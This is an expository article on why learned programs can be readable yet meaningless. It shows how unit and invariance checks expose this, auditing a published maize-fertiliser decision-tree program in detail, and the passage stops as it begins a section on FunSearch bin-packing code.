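# Learned programs that can be read but do not make sense, and what type, unit and invariance constraints can repair

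## What a readable program needs in order to mean something

A learned program is a formula, a decision tree or a short piece of code that an automated search or a training process produced. It can fit on one line. Most machine learning instead produces a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, too many for anyone to work through by hand. Scientists use symbolic regression to search for learned programs in the form of equations that fit their data. Engineers use learned programs to schedule work in workshops, to route vehicles and as policies, which are rules that map what an agent observes to what it does.

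People accept the restriction to short programs largely because they hope to check the result. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) traces the demand for interpretable models to a mismatch between the usual score and what users care about. The score measures how well predictions match recorded answers, but users also care about things they struggle to write into a score, such as whether a hiring decision is legal or what happens when conditions change after training. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (Boussif, Mahfoud et al., 2026) describes the natural sciences as a setting where datasets are small and noisy and prior knowledge limits which formulas are plausible. A scientist who can read a formula can check it against that knowledge.

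All of this assumes that a person who can read the program can also make sense of it, and the two come apart easily.

### A rule for parcels

Take an invented courier firm that delivers by van and by bicycle. It trains a program on a year of its dispatcher's choices. The inputs are each parcel's weight in kilograms and the distance to the customer in kilometres, and the search returns this rule:

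`if weight − distance > 2, send the van; otherwise send a bicycle`

A parcel of 9 kg for a customer 4 km away gives 9 − 4 = 5, which is more than 2, so the van goes. An envelope of 1 kg for a customer 8 km away gives 1 − 8 = −7, so a bicycle goes. The rule is readable in the sense that a person can follow every step and carry it out by hand.

The 5 cannot be 5 kilograms or 5 kilometres, because the calculation subtracted kilometres from kilograms. The weight and the distance each stand for something in the problem, but their difference does not, and neither does the 2 on the other side. A readable step that corresponds to nothing in the problem is semantically incoherent. The defect is easy to overlook because the arithmetic is correct and the variables have ordinary names.

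Suppose the rule nevertheless agrees with the dispatcher on 95 parcels in 100. It does so because of where the firm's customers are. A furniture shop next to the depot sends heavy boxes to the surrounding streets, and a group of law offices on the outskirts receives thin envelopes. The heavy parcels in the firm's records therefore travel shorter distances than the light ones, so subtracting distance from weight separates the two kinds of customer. Someone who knows this can explain why the rule works and predict where it will fail. For example, a 12 kg box of printer paper for a lawyer 11 km away gives 1, so the rule assigns it to a cyclist.

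A reader can follow a program's steps without knowing what each part stands for, and can know both without being able to explain why the program works. In the rule "if weight > 8, send the van", every part stands for something, a weight or a weight limit. The rule may work because the firm's bicycle racks hold 8 kg, which would explain the limit. But if the records contain no parcels between 5 and 12 kg, any limit in that gap would have scored the same, and the search may just have happened to stop at 8. In that case the 8 is an accidental constant, a number that works because of a coincidence in the training data or the search method rather than a feature of the problem.

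A model can use meaningful variables and predict accurately, yet still mislead its users. Lipton discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The association was real in the records, but it arose because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

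### Simulatability and decomposability

Lipton supplied the standard names for two of these ideas, simulatability and decomposability. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". His example is a decision tree node that matches a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The parcel rule is simulatable but not decomposable, because nobody can explain the subtraction intuitively.

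No type of model guarantees either property. People cannot follow a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree, and Lipton thought that some of these could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He was also wary of intuitive explanations. A linear model that predicts flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weakened immune system, and a reader could plausibly explain either sign.

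In practice, researchers who want readable models mostly control their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods that still uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. It describes symbolic regression as a search for short expressions with the same aim. A length limit doesn't rule out expressions that subtract kilometres from kilograms. It may even favour them, because subtracting one number directly from another is shorter than including a conversion factor.

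Decomposability is also awkward to measure. The survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves through an interval. The parcel rule would score well on both. Respondents can see that weight minus distance falls as distance grows and still have no idea what the difference measures.

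*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a general theory of interpretability, draws a sharper distinction between two requirements. A model must combine its concepts in ways simple enough for a person to reason about. It must also have "concept alignment", which means that every symbol, including operators and relations, must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The names in the parcel rule satisfy this second requirement. The paper counts a concept as aligned if the model's number moves in the same direction as the user's judgement, and a heavier parcel does get a larger number. The size of the movement is left as an arbitrary convention, like the choice of units. But the subtraction in the rule depends on those sizes, and to the user a minus sign means taking one amount from another of the same kind, which cannot be done with a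 weight and a distance.

### Why search produces senseless steps

Many learned programs come from genetic programming, a search method that starts with a population of random programs, usually at least several hundred. Each program is a tree, with inputs and constants at the leaves and operations where the branches meet. The system runs every program on a set of training cases, scores the results and picks parents from the better programs. Crossover then moves a branch from one parent into another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. After about ten to fifty rounds, the search returns the best program it has found.

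If one parent contains weight − 3 and another contains distance × 2, crossover can replace the 3 with "distance" from the second tree. The offspring then contains weight − distance, and it runs without error.

Genetic programming systems are designed so that the programs they evolve will run. John Koza, who gave genetic programming much of its standard form, required what he called closure, which means that every function must accept, in any argument position, whatever any other function or input delivers. Without closure, a large share of random grafts would produce programs that crash. Designers usually achieve closure by making every value a plain number. If a function needs a true-or-false value, the system can convert a number into one, for example by treating negative numbers as false. Designers also replace operations that could fail with "protected" versions, so that division by zero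 typically returns 1.

Such conventions can show up in the finished program. With protected division, x / x equals 1 for every x, so the search can easily use it to produce the constant 1. A parcel rule could then contain distance / distance, a ratio that has no meaning in the delivery business.

The score does not remove the meaningless programs that closure allows. It depends only on outputs, so two programs that make the same decisions on the training cases get the same score, even if their steps differ. *Genetic Programming with Model Driven Dimension Repair* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result for rules that schedule clinic appointments. Standard genetic programming combines its ingredients at random and can produce a rule that performs well but has no sensible interpretation. The rules that people designed by hand did worse on the measured objectives but used units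 consistently.

### Units and dimensions

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or mass. A unit is a standard amount used to measure it, such as the metre, the day or the kilogram. Metres and miles are both units of length, so a calculation can mix them after a conversion, but metres cannot be converted into days because days measure time.

Software can track dimensions by storing a list of exponents with each quantity. Boussif and colleagues use seven exponents, one for each base unit. Velocity, in metres per second, has an exponent of 1 for metres, −1 for seconds and 0 for the rest. To multiply two quantities, the program adds their lists, so velocity times time gives a length because the exponents for seconds cancel. Velocity plus time has no valid list of exponents, so the software treats it as undefined. A quantity whose exponents are all 0 is a dimensionless number,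 such as a count, a ratio or a probability.

The complete rules are short. Zhang and colleagues list those for arithmetic and for choices between alternatives. The last row of the table follows Boussif and colleagues, and *SymbolicLM* (2026) gives the same rule in plain words to a language model that searches for formulas.

| Operation | Condition on the inputs | Dimension of the result |
|---|---|---|
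| a + b, a − b, larger of a and b, smaller of a and b | a and b have the same dimension | the same dimension |
| a × b | none | exponents add |
| a / b | none | exponents subtract |
| a², √a | none | exponents double, exponents halve |
| if p then a, else b | a and b have the same dimension | the same dimension |
| exponential, logarithm, sine | dimensionless | dimensionless |

Comparison follows the same rule as subtraction, because a exceeds b exactly when a − b is positive. A program is dimensionally consistent if it adds, subtracts and compares only quantities of the same dimension and meets the other conditions in the table. The parcel rule violates the condition in the first row.

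The condition on exponentials follows from the function's series, exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on. If x were a length, the sum would add a pure number to a length, then to an area, then to a volume. Three metres would give exp(3), about 20. The same length in centimetres would give exp(300), a number with 131 digits, and the factor that converts one into the other would not work for a length of two metres. Logarithms cause less trouble, because going from metres to centimetres adds the same amount, about 4.6, to the logarithm of every length, so the difference between two logarithms stays the same. A checker that works through the formula one operation at a time will still reject log a − log b for two lengths and accept log(a/b), which is the same number, so the rules constrain how one writes a formula as well as what it computes.

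Enforcing these rules breaks closure, because some functions no longer accept some inputs, and the designers have to decide how to handle the illegal combinations. Babovic and Keijzer, in *Genetic programming as a model induction engine*, described a "dimensionally aware" version of the method and thought it arguably more useful for scientific discovery. The thesis *Scientific Discovery using Genetic Programming* says the search should "get the dimensions right" as well as fit the data.

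Dimensional consistency is a weak requirement. It allows a program to add the number of parcels in a van to the probability of rain, because both are dimensionless. It also allows adding the torque on a bolt to the energy in a battery, because torque and energy happen to have the same dimensions.

### When a statement about measurements has meaning

Measurement theory explains why mixing dimensions is a mistake and not just bad style. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, explains the dominant version of the theory using rigid rods. Laying two rods side by side shows which is longer, and laying them end to end produces a longer one. To measure length is to assign numbers that mirror these facts, so that a longer rod gets a larger number and the number for two joined rods is the sum of their separate numbers. Many assignments meet these conditions, including inches and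 centimetres, and nothing about the rods favours either unit.

The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens concluded from this in the 1940s that people should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate assignment they pick. He sorted scales by the changes each one allows, which measurement theorists now call admissible transformations. Length and weight are ratio scales, on which one may multiply every value by the same positive number. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, on which one may also shift the zero. An ordinal scale, such as a ranking of rocks by hardness, allows any change that keeps the order.

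A statement about measurements is meaningful if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible change of scale. "This person is taller than that one" meets this condition because its truth value is the same in every unit of length. "This person's height in centimetres exceeds their weight in kilograms" does not. For someone who is 180 cm tall and weighs 75 kg, the comparison is true, but it becomes false when height is measured in metres, since 1.8 is less than 75. Requiring centimetres and kilograms would fix the answer, but only by assuming a conversion factor of one centimetre per kilogram, and any comparison could be made to count as meaningful by assuming such a factor.

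The definition of meaningfulness can also catch errors that a dimension check misses. If yesterday was 10 °C and today is 20 °C, the claim "today is twice as warm" passes a dimension check because it compares two temperatures. But in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 50 and 68, so the ratio is no longer two. Meaningfulness and dimensional analysis are still closely related, and Falmagne and Narens (1983) note that the methods of dimensional analysis in physics can be viewed as a form of measurement-theoretic meaningfulness.

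Measurement theorists themselves have doubted the definition. Falmagne and Narens used a concept that differed from the usual one in a respect they considered critical. A more basic worry is that the standard theories assumed, without much argument, that a statement is meaningful if admissible transformations leave its truth value unchanged. The statement "this person's height times weight exceeds that person's height times weight" keeps its truth value in all units, but it is hard to say what it is about. Failing the invariance test is still good evidence of a problem, but passing it is weaker evidence that a statement is meaningful.

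Other critics have made the opposite objection, that the test is too strict. Hand reports the argument that one can do arithmetic on numbers wherever they came from. He distinguishes measurement that aims to represent how things are related from measurement that aims to predict, and notes that accurate prediction doesn't require understanding the mechanism, just as many people drive well without knowing how a car works. He would also allow more freedom to someone looking for unexpected patterns than to someone building or testing a model. This is a serious defence of the parcel rule. The firm's scales always read kilograms and its maps always give kilometres, so the rule is well defined. If it also predicts the dispatcher well, the subtraction may not matter as long as the town stays as it was. It becomes a problem when the town changes, for example when the lawyers order paper.

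### The rescaling test

Applying the definition to a whole program takes some care, because a program's constants can have units. The rule "if weight > 8" goes wrong if a clerk enters grams and leaves the 8 unchanged, although the rule itself is sound. The 8 means 8 kilograms, so it has to become 8000. Hand states the underlying principle that changing the unit of length should produce balancing changes on both sides of a formula.

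The rescaling test builds on this. Change the unit of one input, and ask whether adjusting the constants already in the program can restore its decisions. In symbols, let f(x₁, …, xₙ; c₁, …, cₖ) be the program's decision, with inputs x and constants c. Choose an input, say x₁, and a conversion factor λ, which is 1000 for kilometres to metres. The program passes for that input if there are new constants c₁′, …, cₖ′ such that

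f(λx₁, x₂, …, xₙ; c₁′, …, cₖ′) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; c₁, …, cₖ)

for all values of the inputs. The tester may change the value of a constant but may not add one.

The only constant in the parcel rule is the 2. When distance is in metres, the rule becomes weight − distance > c, where the tester can choose any c to replace the 2. The 9 kg parcel going 4 km used to get the van. For it to get the van again, c must be below 9 − 4000 = −3991. A 3 kg parcel going 2 km used to get a bicycle, because 3 − 2 = 1. For it to get a bicycle again, c must be at least 3 − 2000 = −1997. No number meets both conditions, so the rule fails. The cause is an unwritten factor of 1 kilogram per kilometre in front of the distance. This is a hidden constant, a factor (often 1) that carries the units needed to make a mixed expression consistent. The tester cannot adjust it because it is not written in the rule.

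A rule that sends the van when weight × distance > 30, with distance in kilometres, makes the same decisions in metres if the threshold becomes 30,000. A rule with no constants can also give the same results in either unit. If the firm only ranks its parcels by weight × distance, switching to metres multiplies every score by 1000 and the order stays the same.

The test depends heavily on the ban on new constants. If the search had returned weight − 2 × distance > 2, the tester could have changed the multiplier to 0.002 and the rule would have passed, although subtracting a multiple of the distance makes no more sense to a courier than before. The test detects a missing conversion factor, but if the program already includes one, someone still has to find out whether it stands for anything. The test also cannot check an input that has no unit, such as a count, because there is nothing to rescale.

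### What an audit has to deliver

Auditing a program means checking it well enough to predict its behaviour, explain why it works, find where it fails and correct it. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar list of what people want to do with an interpretable model: simulate its output, distil knowledge from it, verify its decisions, debug its failures and control it.

Prediction requires the least of a program, since a reader can predict what even a semantically incoherent program will do. Anyone can work out what the parcel rule will do with a given parcel, and a little algebra gives the answer for every parcel. A parcel goes by bicycle whenever its weight in kilograms is no more than its distance in kilometres plus 2, so a cyclist would get a 30 kg parcel for a customer 28 km away.

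Explaining why the rule works is harder, because the reason involves a furniture shop and some law offices that don't appear in the rule. The auditor has to inspect the town, or at least the records. If the rule's parts stood for things, the auditor would at least know where to start looking.

Running the program on more cases can reveal failures, but only if those cases differ from the training cases in the relevant way. Researchers commonly split one set of records at random into training and test sets. For the pneumonia model, such a split would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in both sets had received the same aggressive treatment. Recognizing the danger required knowing how hospitals treat asthma patients.

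A rule's meaning matters most when someone has to correct it. Suppose the courier firm buys bicycles with racks that hold 15 kg. In the rule "if weight > 8, send the van", the obvious repair is to change the 8 to 15. The parcel rule contains no weight limit to change. Raising its 2 to 14 sets the limit at 15 kg for customers 1 km away, but at 25 kg for customers 11 km away.

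## A fertiliser program that subtracts days from kilograms of nitrogen

The parcel rule has a published counterpart in farming. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that turns a policy into a short Python program of if-else tests. One of these programs decides how much nitrogen fertiliser to put on a maize field each day. It reproduces a human expert's decisions exactly, and its first line subtracts the number of days since planting from the kilograms of nitrogen applied so far.

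This program is easier to audit than most learned programs because the expert's rule is public and three lines long. For most of them, nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation would look like.

### How INTERPRETER copies a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the resulting policy is usually a neural network. INTERPRETER fits a decision tree to imitate a finished policy, which Kohler and colleagues call the oracle. The oracle can be a neural network or, as in the maize example, a person's rule.

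The system records situations and the oracle's action in each one, and fits a tree to these pairs with CART, a standard algorithm from 1984. The tree then acts in the simulated environment. Its mistakes lead to situations that the oracle would not have reached, so the system looks up what the oracle would do there, adds those answers to the data and fits a new tree. Kohler and colleagues fitted ten trees this way in most of their experiments, with 10,000 time steps of new data for each, and kept the one that performed best. A final step, which involves no learning, writes the tree out as if-else statements and merges redundant branches.

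An ordinary decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, while an oblique tree can also compare a weighted sum of features. The software's documentation page, *Interpreter* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), gives the general form as a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ and so on, with any coefficients. But INTERPRETER only allows a test to use a single feature or the difference between two features, with the weights fixed at 1 and −1. CART chooses the features and the threshold, but it cannot choose a conversion factor between the two features.

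Differences make sense in the video games on which Kohler and colleagues did much of their testing. The features there are positions on a screen, so a player's position minus its previous position is a speed. On the Atari games, trees that could test only single features did not get close to the oracle's score, even with many tests. Programs that could use differences matched or beat the oracle on six of the eight games with 64 nodes. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences do not hinder interpretability because they are still "very human understandable", for example as a distance along one axis.

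That argument depends on the features being positions. The standard maize task has twelve variables, which make 66 pairs. By a count made for this reference, only 14 pairs have matching dimensions, even if growth-stage codes are treated as ordinary numbers. One of the 14 is rainfall minus the water plants transpire, which an agronomist would recognise as part of a water balance. The other 52 include temperature minus leaf count and rainfall minus days. INTERPRETER adds all 66 differences to the data in the same way because it has no information about units.

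### The schedule behind the program

Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022), in *gym-DSSAT*, built the maize task on DSSAT, a crop simulator that agronomists have used and extended for three decades. The simulated field is modelled on a 1982 experiment at the University of Florida's farm in Gainesville, with new random weather each season. Each day the agent observes the field and chooses how much nitrogen to apply, from 0 to 200 kilograms per hectare (kg/ha). Its reward is the nitrogen that the plants take up minus half the nitrogen it has just applied, so over-fertilising lowers the reward.

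The expert policy is the schedule from the original field experiment:

| Days after planting | Nitrogen (kg/ha) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 27 |
| 45 | 35 |
| 80 | 54 |

A shorter workshop paper on the same simulator, *Learning Crop Management by Reinforcement* (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues), states that the three applications depend only on the number of days after planting, not on the weather, the state of the crop or the nitrogen already applied.

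In simulation, this schedule raised the average grain yield from 1,141 kg/ha without fertiliser to 3,687 kg/ha. A neural network that Gautron and colleagues trained on the task used 28% less nitrogen and produced 3,463 kg/ha. They wrote that such a learned policy still needed explaining, including which variables mattered most, how their values changed the dose and whether all this agreed with agronomic knowledge. Kohler and colleagues applied INTERPRETER to the expert's schedule rather than to that network, so their program describes a rule that anyone could already look up. That limits the program's practical value but makes it a good test of what people can find out by reading a learned program.

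### The listing

The program consists of five tests. Each day it starts at test A and follows the table until it reaches a dose:

| Test | Condition | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50` | go to B | 0 kg/ha |
| B | `nitrogen - grain_weight < 13.50` | go to C | go to E |
| C | `nitrogen - days_planting < -39.50` | go to D | 0 kg/ha |
| D | `nitrogen - maize_growing < -5.00` | 0 kg/ha | 27 kg/ha |
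| E | `nitrogen - biomass < -930.64` | 54 kg/ha | 35 kg/ha |

The conditions, their order and the doses come from the published listing, a block of nested Python `if` and `else` lines. The way the tests connect was reconstructed for this reference. Python uses indentation to match each `else` to its `if`, and the listing has five tests but only four `else` lines, so one test has no instruction for when it fails.

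The program's behaviour shows where the gap must be. The program follows the expert's schedule only if the `else` that leads to the biomass test belongs to the grain test, as above, and if failing the first test means no fertiliser. If that `else` belonged to the first line, the first test would fail on the day of planting, when nitrogen and days are both 0, and with no biomass in the field the program would return 35 kg. It would return another dose on each of the next two days.

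The names appear to match variables that Gautron and colleagues describe, and the program's arithmetic supports this inference because it gives the right doses with those variables. `nitrogen` is the total fertiliser nitrogen applied so far in the season, `biomass` is the dry weight of the plants above ground and `grain_weight` is the dry weight of the grain, all in kg/ha. `days_planting` is the number of days since planting. `maize_growing` is the simulator's code for the growth stage. These codes serve more as labels than as numbers, since a germinated crop has code 8, a newly emerged crop has code 9, and later codes run from 1 to 6 at harvest maturity.

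### One season, day by day

The usual reason for preferring decision trees to neural networks is that people can read a tree's predictions from the root to the leaves (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026, *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*). The table shows the result of doing this for a whole season. The calculation, made for this reference from the published listing, assumes that each day's nitrogen total includes all earlier doses but not the one about to be chosen.

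| Days after planting | Nitrogen so far (kg/ha) | Nitrogen − days | Path through the program | Dose (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 0 | 0 to −17 | not below −17.5 | 0 |
| 18–39 | 0 | −18 to −39 | below −17.5, but not below −39.5 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | −40 | below −39.5, growth-stage test fails | 27 |
| 41–44 | 27 | −14 to −17 | not below −17.5 | 0 |
| 45 | 27 | −18 | below −17.5, grain test fails, low biomass | 35 |
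| 46–79 | 62 | 16 to −17 | not below −17.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 62 | −18 | below −17.5, grain test fails, high biomass | 54 |
| 81–133 | 116 | 35 to −17 | not below −17.5 | 0 |

The doses and dates match the schedule. Kohler and colleagues give day 39 for the first dose in their text, but the threshold of −39.5 puts it on day 40, as in the simulator papers. The amounts are correct only if the biomass is below about 958 kg/ha on day 45 and above about 993 kg/ha on day 80, which is plausible for a crop growing over those five weeks.

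Most of the tests have a plain meaning in a normal season. There is no grain yet on days 45 and 80, so `nitrogen - grain_weight < 13.50` only checks whether the first dose is still to come. The biomass test separates the second dose from the third by the size of the crop. Nitrogen hardly affects it, since 27 or 62 is small next to 930, and `biomass > 975` would give the same results on those two days. The growth-stage test has no effect, because the program reaches it on day 40, when the stage code is between 1 and 3, and it could block the dose only if the code were above 5. It is probably there because of how INTERPRETER collects data. Earlier trees that applied no nitrogen would have produced seasons in which the total was still 0 at harvest, with a stage code of 6.

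The test with −17.5 is hard to translate this way. It triggers both the second and the third dose, each time because the difference has just reached −18.

### Where −17.5 comes from

The second dose is due on day 45, when the field has received 27 kg/ha, and 27 − 45 = −18. The third is due on day 80, when the field has received 62 kg/ha, and 62 − 80 = −18. One threshold can trigger both because the second dose adds 35 kg/ha and the third is due 35 days later, which brings the difference back to −18.

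The two numbers are unrelated in the expert's schedule. They are equal only because nitrogen is measured in kilograms per hectare and time in days. The value −17.5 is an accidental constant, in the sense used for the parcel rule.

The tree-fitting software, scikit-learn, places each threshold halfway between neighbouring values in the training data, which accounts for the fractions. The threshold −17.5 is halfway between −17 and −18, and −39.5 is halfway between −39 and −40. The 13.5 kg in the grain test has no agronomic significance. It is half of the first dose, because the difference between nitrogen and grain goes from 0 to 27 when the farmer applies that dose.

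INTERPRETER could have found the schedule, since it is allowed to test `days_planting` alone. A tree that does this needs six thresholds, one on each side of days 40, 45 and 80. The published program is incoherent but has only five tests, so a cap on the number of leaves favours it.

CART also favours the subtraction because it picks one test at a time, taking whichever gives the largest immediate improvement, and its score does not penalise mixing kilograms with days. Over the first 133 days after planting, the test `nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50` puts all three fertilising days in a group of only 25 days. A single cut on the date that keeps all three together leaves at least 80 days in the group.

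### What happens off the schedule

In effect, every kilogram of nitrogen postpones the next dose by a day. The expert's schedule has no such link, so the program stops matching it as soon as the nitrogen total differs from the expected one. The examples below are calculations made for this reference.

Suppose a farmer applies 20 kg/ha at planting. The schedule still gives 27 kg on day 40. In the program, nitrogen minus days reaches 20 − 38 = −18 on day 38. The nitrogen total is already above 13.5, so the grain test fails and the program returns the second dose of 35 kg instead of the 27 kg dose. Its next dose comes on day 73.

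The same link makes the program hard to correct, although the paper's title calls these policies editable. If an agronomist raises the second dose from 35 to 45 kg, the total after day 45 is 72 kg/ha and the difference does not reach −18 again until day 90, so the third dose arrives ten days late. If the agronomist instead cuts the first dose from 27 to 20 kg, the difference on day 41 is 20 − 41 = −21, already below the threshold, and the program returns the second dose one day after the first.

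Kohler and colleagues did show that editing can work. In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned program left rescued divers underwater because the game gives no reward for bringing each one up. They added two lines at the top that send the player upwards once it has collected a diver. The share of cases where the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Nobody has to understand the rest of the program to make such an edit, because the new lines override it. In the maize program, a line added at the top would still affect the rest of the program. An extra line that gives 45 kg on day 45 raises the nitrogen total just as much, and the third dose still moves to day 90.

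Some branches would matter only late in the season. After the third dose the total is 116 kg/ha, so the difference falls below −17.5 again on day 134. By then a healthy crop's grain far exceeds the nitrogen total, so the grain test passes and the program returns nothing. On day 156 the difference is 116 − 156 = −40, so the −39.5 test also passes. The program would then return another 27 kg, the dose meant for day 40.

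A normal crop does not grow that long. Gautron and colleagues report an average episode of 156 days, but this includes the days before planting. Half of the plants had germinated by day 22 of the simulation and half were at harvest maturity by day 155, about 133 days later. Even if germination takes a week, the harvest comes more than two weeks before the unwanted dose. The standard deviation of the maturity date is only 5 days. Tests can therefore show perfect agreement even if the program contains a wrong instruction, which would take effect with a slower-growing variety or at a colder site.

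The program could give a wrong instruction sooner if the crop failed. If a field still had less than about 100 kg/ha of grain on day 134, the grain test would fail, and with normal biomass the program would return 54 kg of nitrogen for a crop close to harvest. Unfertilised fields averaged 1,141 kg/ha of grain in the simulations, so this would happen only in a very bad season, when a farmer would least want to pay for more fertiliser.

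### Pounds per acre

For the rescaling test, suppose the simulator reports the nitrogen total in pounds per acre, the unit American farmers commonly use for fertiliser, while everything else stays the same, including the doses. One kilogram per hectare is about 0.892 pounds per acre. These figures are again calculations made for this reference.

The first dose stays on day 40, because the total before it is zero in either unit. That dose brings the total to 24.1 pounds per acre. The difference falls below −17.5 on day 42, since 24.1 − 42 = −17.9, so the second dose comes three days early. It raises the total to 55.3, and the next dose comes on day 73 instead of day 80.

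The tester may now adjust the constants. For the second dose to fall on day 45 rather than day 44, the threshold must lie between 24.1 − 45 = −20.9 and 24.1 − 44 = −19.9. For the third dose to fall on day 80 rather than day 79, it must lie between 55.3 − 80 = −24.7 and 55.3 − 79 = −23.7. These ranges do not overlap, so no single threshold restores both dates.

Changing the other constants doesn't help. Only two conditions in the program involve the date, and the one with −39.5 has to pick out day 40 for the first dose. That leaves one threshold to time the other two doses, so the program fails the test.

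The program has an implicit constant of 1 kg/ha per day in front of `days_planting`. If both tests that involve the date wrote it out, the tester could change it to 0.892, change −17.5 to −15.6 and −39.5 to −35.2, and recover the original dates. Kohler and colleagues mention coefficients other than 1 as a possible extension of INTERPRETER. Such a coefficient would let the program pass the rescaling test, but each extra kilogram of fertiliser per hectare would still offset one day of waiting.

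### Same unit, different substance

A unit check during the search would have forbidden `nitrogen - days_planting`, which subtracts a time from a mass per area, and would also have forbidden subtracting a growth-stage code from the nitrogen total. The search could still have used the date on its own, and the six-threshold tree that states the schedule correctly would have passed. Kohler and colleagues report no run with this check on the maize task, so we don't know whether CART would have found that tree. Still, the check would have removed the most damaging feature of the published program, the comparison that ties the dates to the doses.

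A unit constraint would have allowed the other two differences, `nitrogen - grain_weight` and `nitrogen - biomass`, because nitrogen, grain and biomass are all in kg/ha. If someone converted all three to pounds per acre, changing the −930.64 in the biomass test to −830.30 would keep the test's results the same.

The two subtractions are semantically incoherent even though their units agree. A kilogram of nitrogen and a kilogram of maize are not comparable for a farmer. Adding fertiliser to the soil does not reduce the weight of the plants by the same amount, and nothing in the field corresponds to the difference. The extra 54 kg for a failed crop comes from one of these subtractions, because the program compares 116 kg of nitrogen with the weight of the grain and treats too little grain as a sign that the next dose is due.

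A stricter check could treat kilograms of nitrogen and kilograms of dry matter as different units, but only if the data were labelled that way. In their 2022 description of the variables, Gautron and colleagues give both cumulative nitrogen and biomass in "kg/ha". In the corresponding table of the workshop paper, they give nitrogen in "kg N/ha" and biomass in "kg/ha". A checker that compared these labels literally would allow the subtraction under the first table and reject it under the second, although both tables describe the same simulator variable.

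The game programs have a milder form of the same problem. The published Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier vertical position from the player's earlier horizontal position. Both are screen coordinates, so the subtraction passes a unit check, but the result is not a distance along any axis. The defence that people can understand differences between quantities holds for only some of the pairs that INTERPRETER may choose.

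### The case for the program

Kohler and colleagues report that the maize program matches the expert's actions with 100% accuracy and earns the same average reward. The day-by-day trace is consistent with this. Accuracy is a weak test here, because a program that never fertilised would match the schedule on about 98% of days, but the published program also gets the three days when fertiliser is due right. The result covers only the situations that arose in testing, where the field had received exactly 0, 27, 62 or 116 kg/ha of nitrogen at the expected times, so it doesn't show how the program responds to any other total.

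They also report that an expert from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, validated the program's feature importance, and that it matches agronomic principles. Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the tree's decisions. An agronomist can reasonably agree that nitrogen, time since planting and growth stage matter when growing maize without accepting any of the subtractions. The program goes wrong in how it combines the inputs, which the ranking does not describe.

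Similarly, the paper's agronomic explanation may be good advice about maize, but it does not describe this program. Kohler and colleagues write that maize needs the most nitrogen during grain filling, so considering the growth stage as well as the date is essential. However, the expert's schedule does not depend on the growth stage, and the program's growth-stage test never changes a dose in a normal season. The last dose comes before grain filling begins, according to the average dates that Gautron and colleagues give.

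Despite these problems, the program succeeds as a compact prediction of the expert's actions. INTERPRETER had to recover a policy from examples, with no knowledge of farming, and it made no errors in five tests. Fixed units keep the subtraction well defined, as they do in the parcel rule. But Kohler and colleagues also present the program as an interpretation of the expert's heuristic, and that heuristic does not connect the size of one dose with the date of the next.

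Assuming that a maize field uses 1 kg/ha of nitrogen per day would make the units of the subtraction consistent, but this reading fits the program poorly. Nitrogen minus days would then be the fertiliser supplied minus the fertiliser used, and the program would top up the field whenever the deficit grew too large. Gautron and colleagues note that uptake varies with the growth stage and is greatest around silking, so a constant daily rate would be a poor model. The program's behaviour is a stronger objection. When the field starts with an extra 20 kg/ha, a rule that tracked a deficit would wait longer before fertilising or apply less, but the program gives its first dose two days earlier than usual and increases it from 27 kg to 35 kg.

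## Bin-packing code that experts could not explain from its text

Unlike the fertiliser program, most learned programs have no public rule to check them against. One well-documented attempt to read such programs concerns bin packing. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented several short programs, found by the AI company Google DeepMind's FunSearch system, that packed simulated items better than the standard rules. Herrmann and Pallez tried to work out why the programs did so well in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025, revised 2026). They could explain one program from its text, but another only by running it and recording what it did.

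### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The same problem comes up when a workshop cuts orders from standard lengths of material or a data centre assigns jobs to computers.

A common approach is to use a priority function, which takes the size s of the new item and the remaining capacity b of each bin with enough room, and scores those bins. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. Empty bins are always included, so the function also determines when to open a new one. The usual benchmark, Best Fit, uses the score s − b, which is highest for the bin that would have the least room left. Worst Fit picks the open bin with the most room, and First Fit picks the first bin in the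 list that has enough room.

Best Fit can leave gaps too small for any later item, a weakness that all the programs below exploit. Suppose bins hold 150 and no item is smaller than 20. An item of 60 arrives, and two open bins have 75 and 90 left. Best Fit picks the bin with 75, which leaves a gap of 15, whereas the other bin would have kept a usable 30.

### How FunSearch writes a priority function

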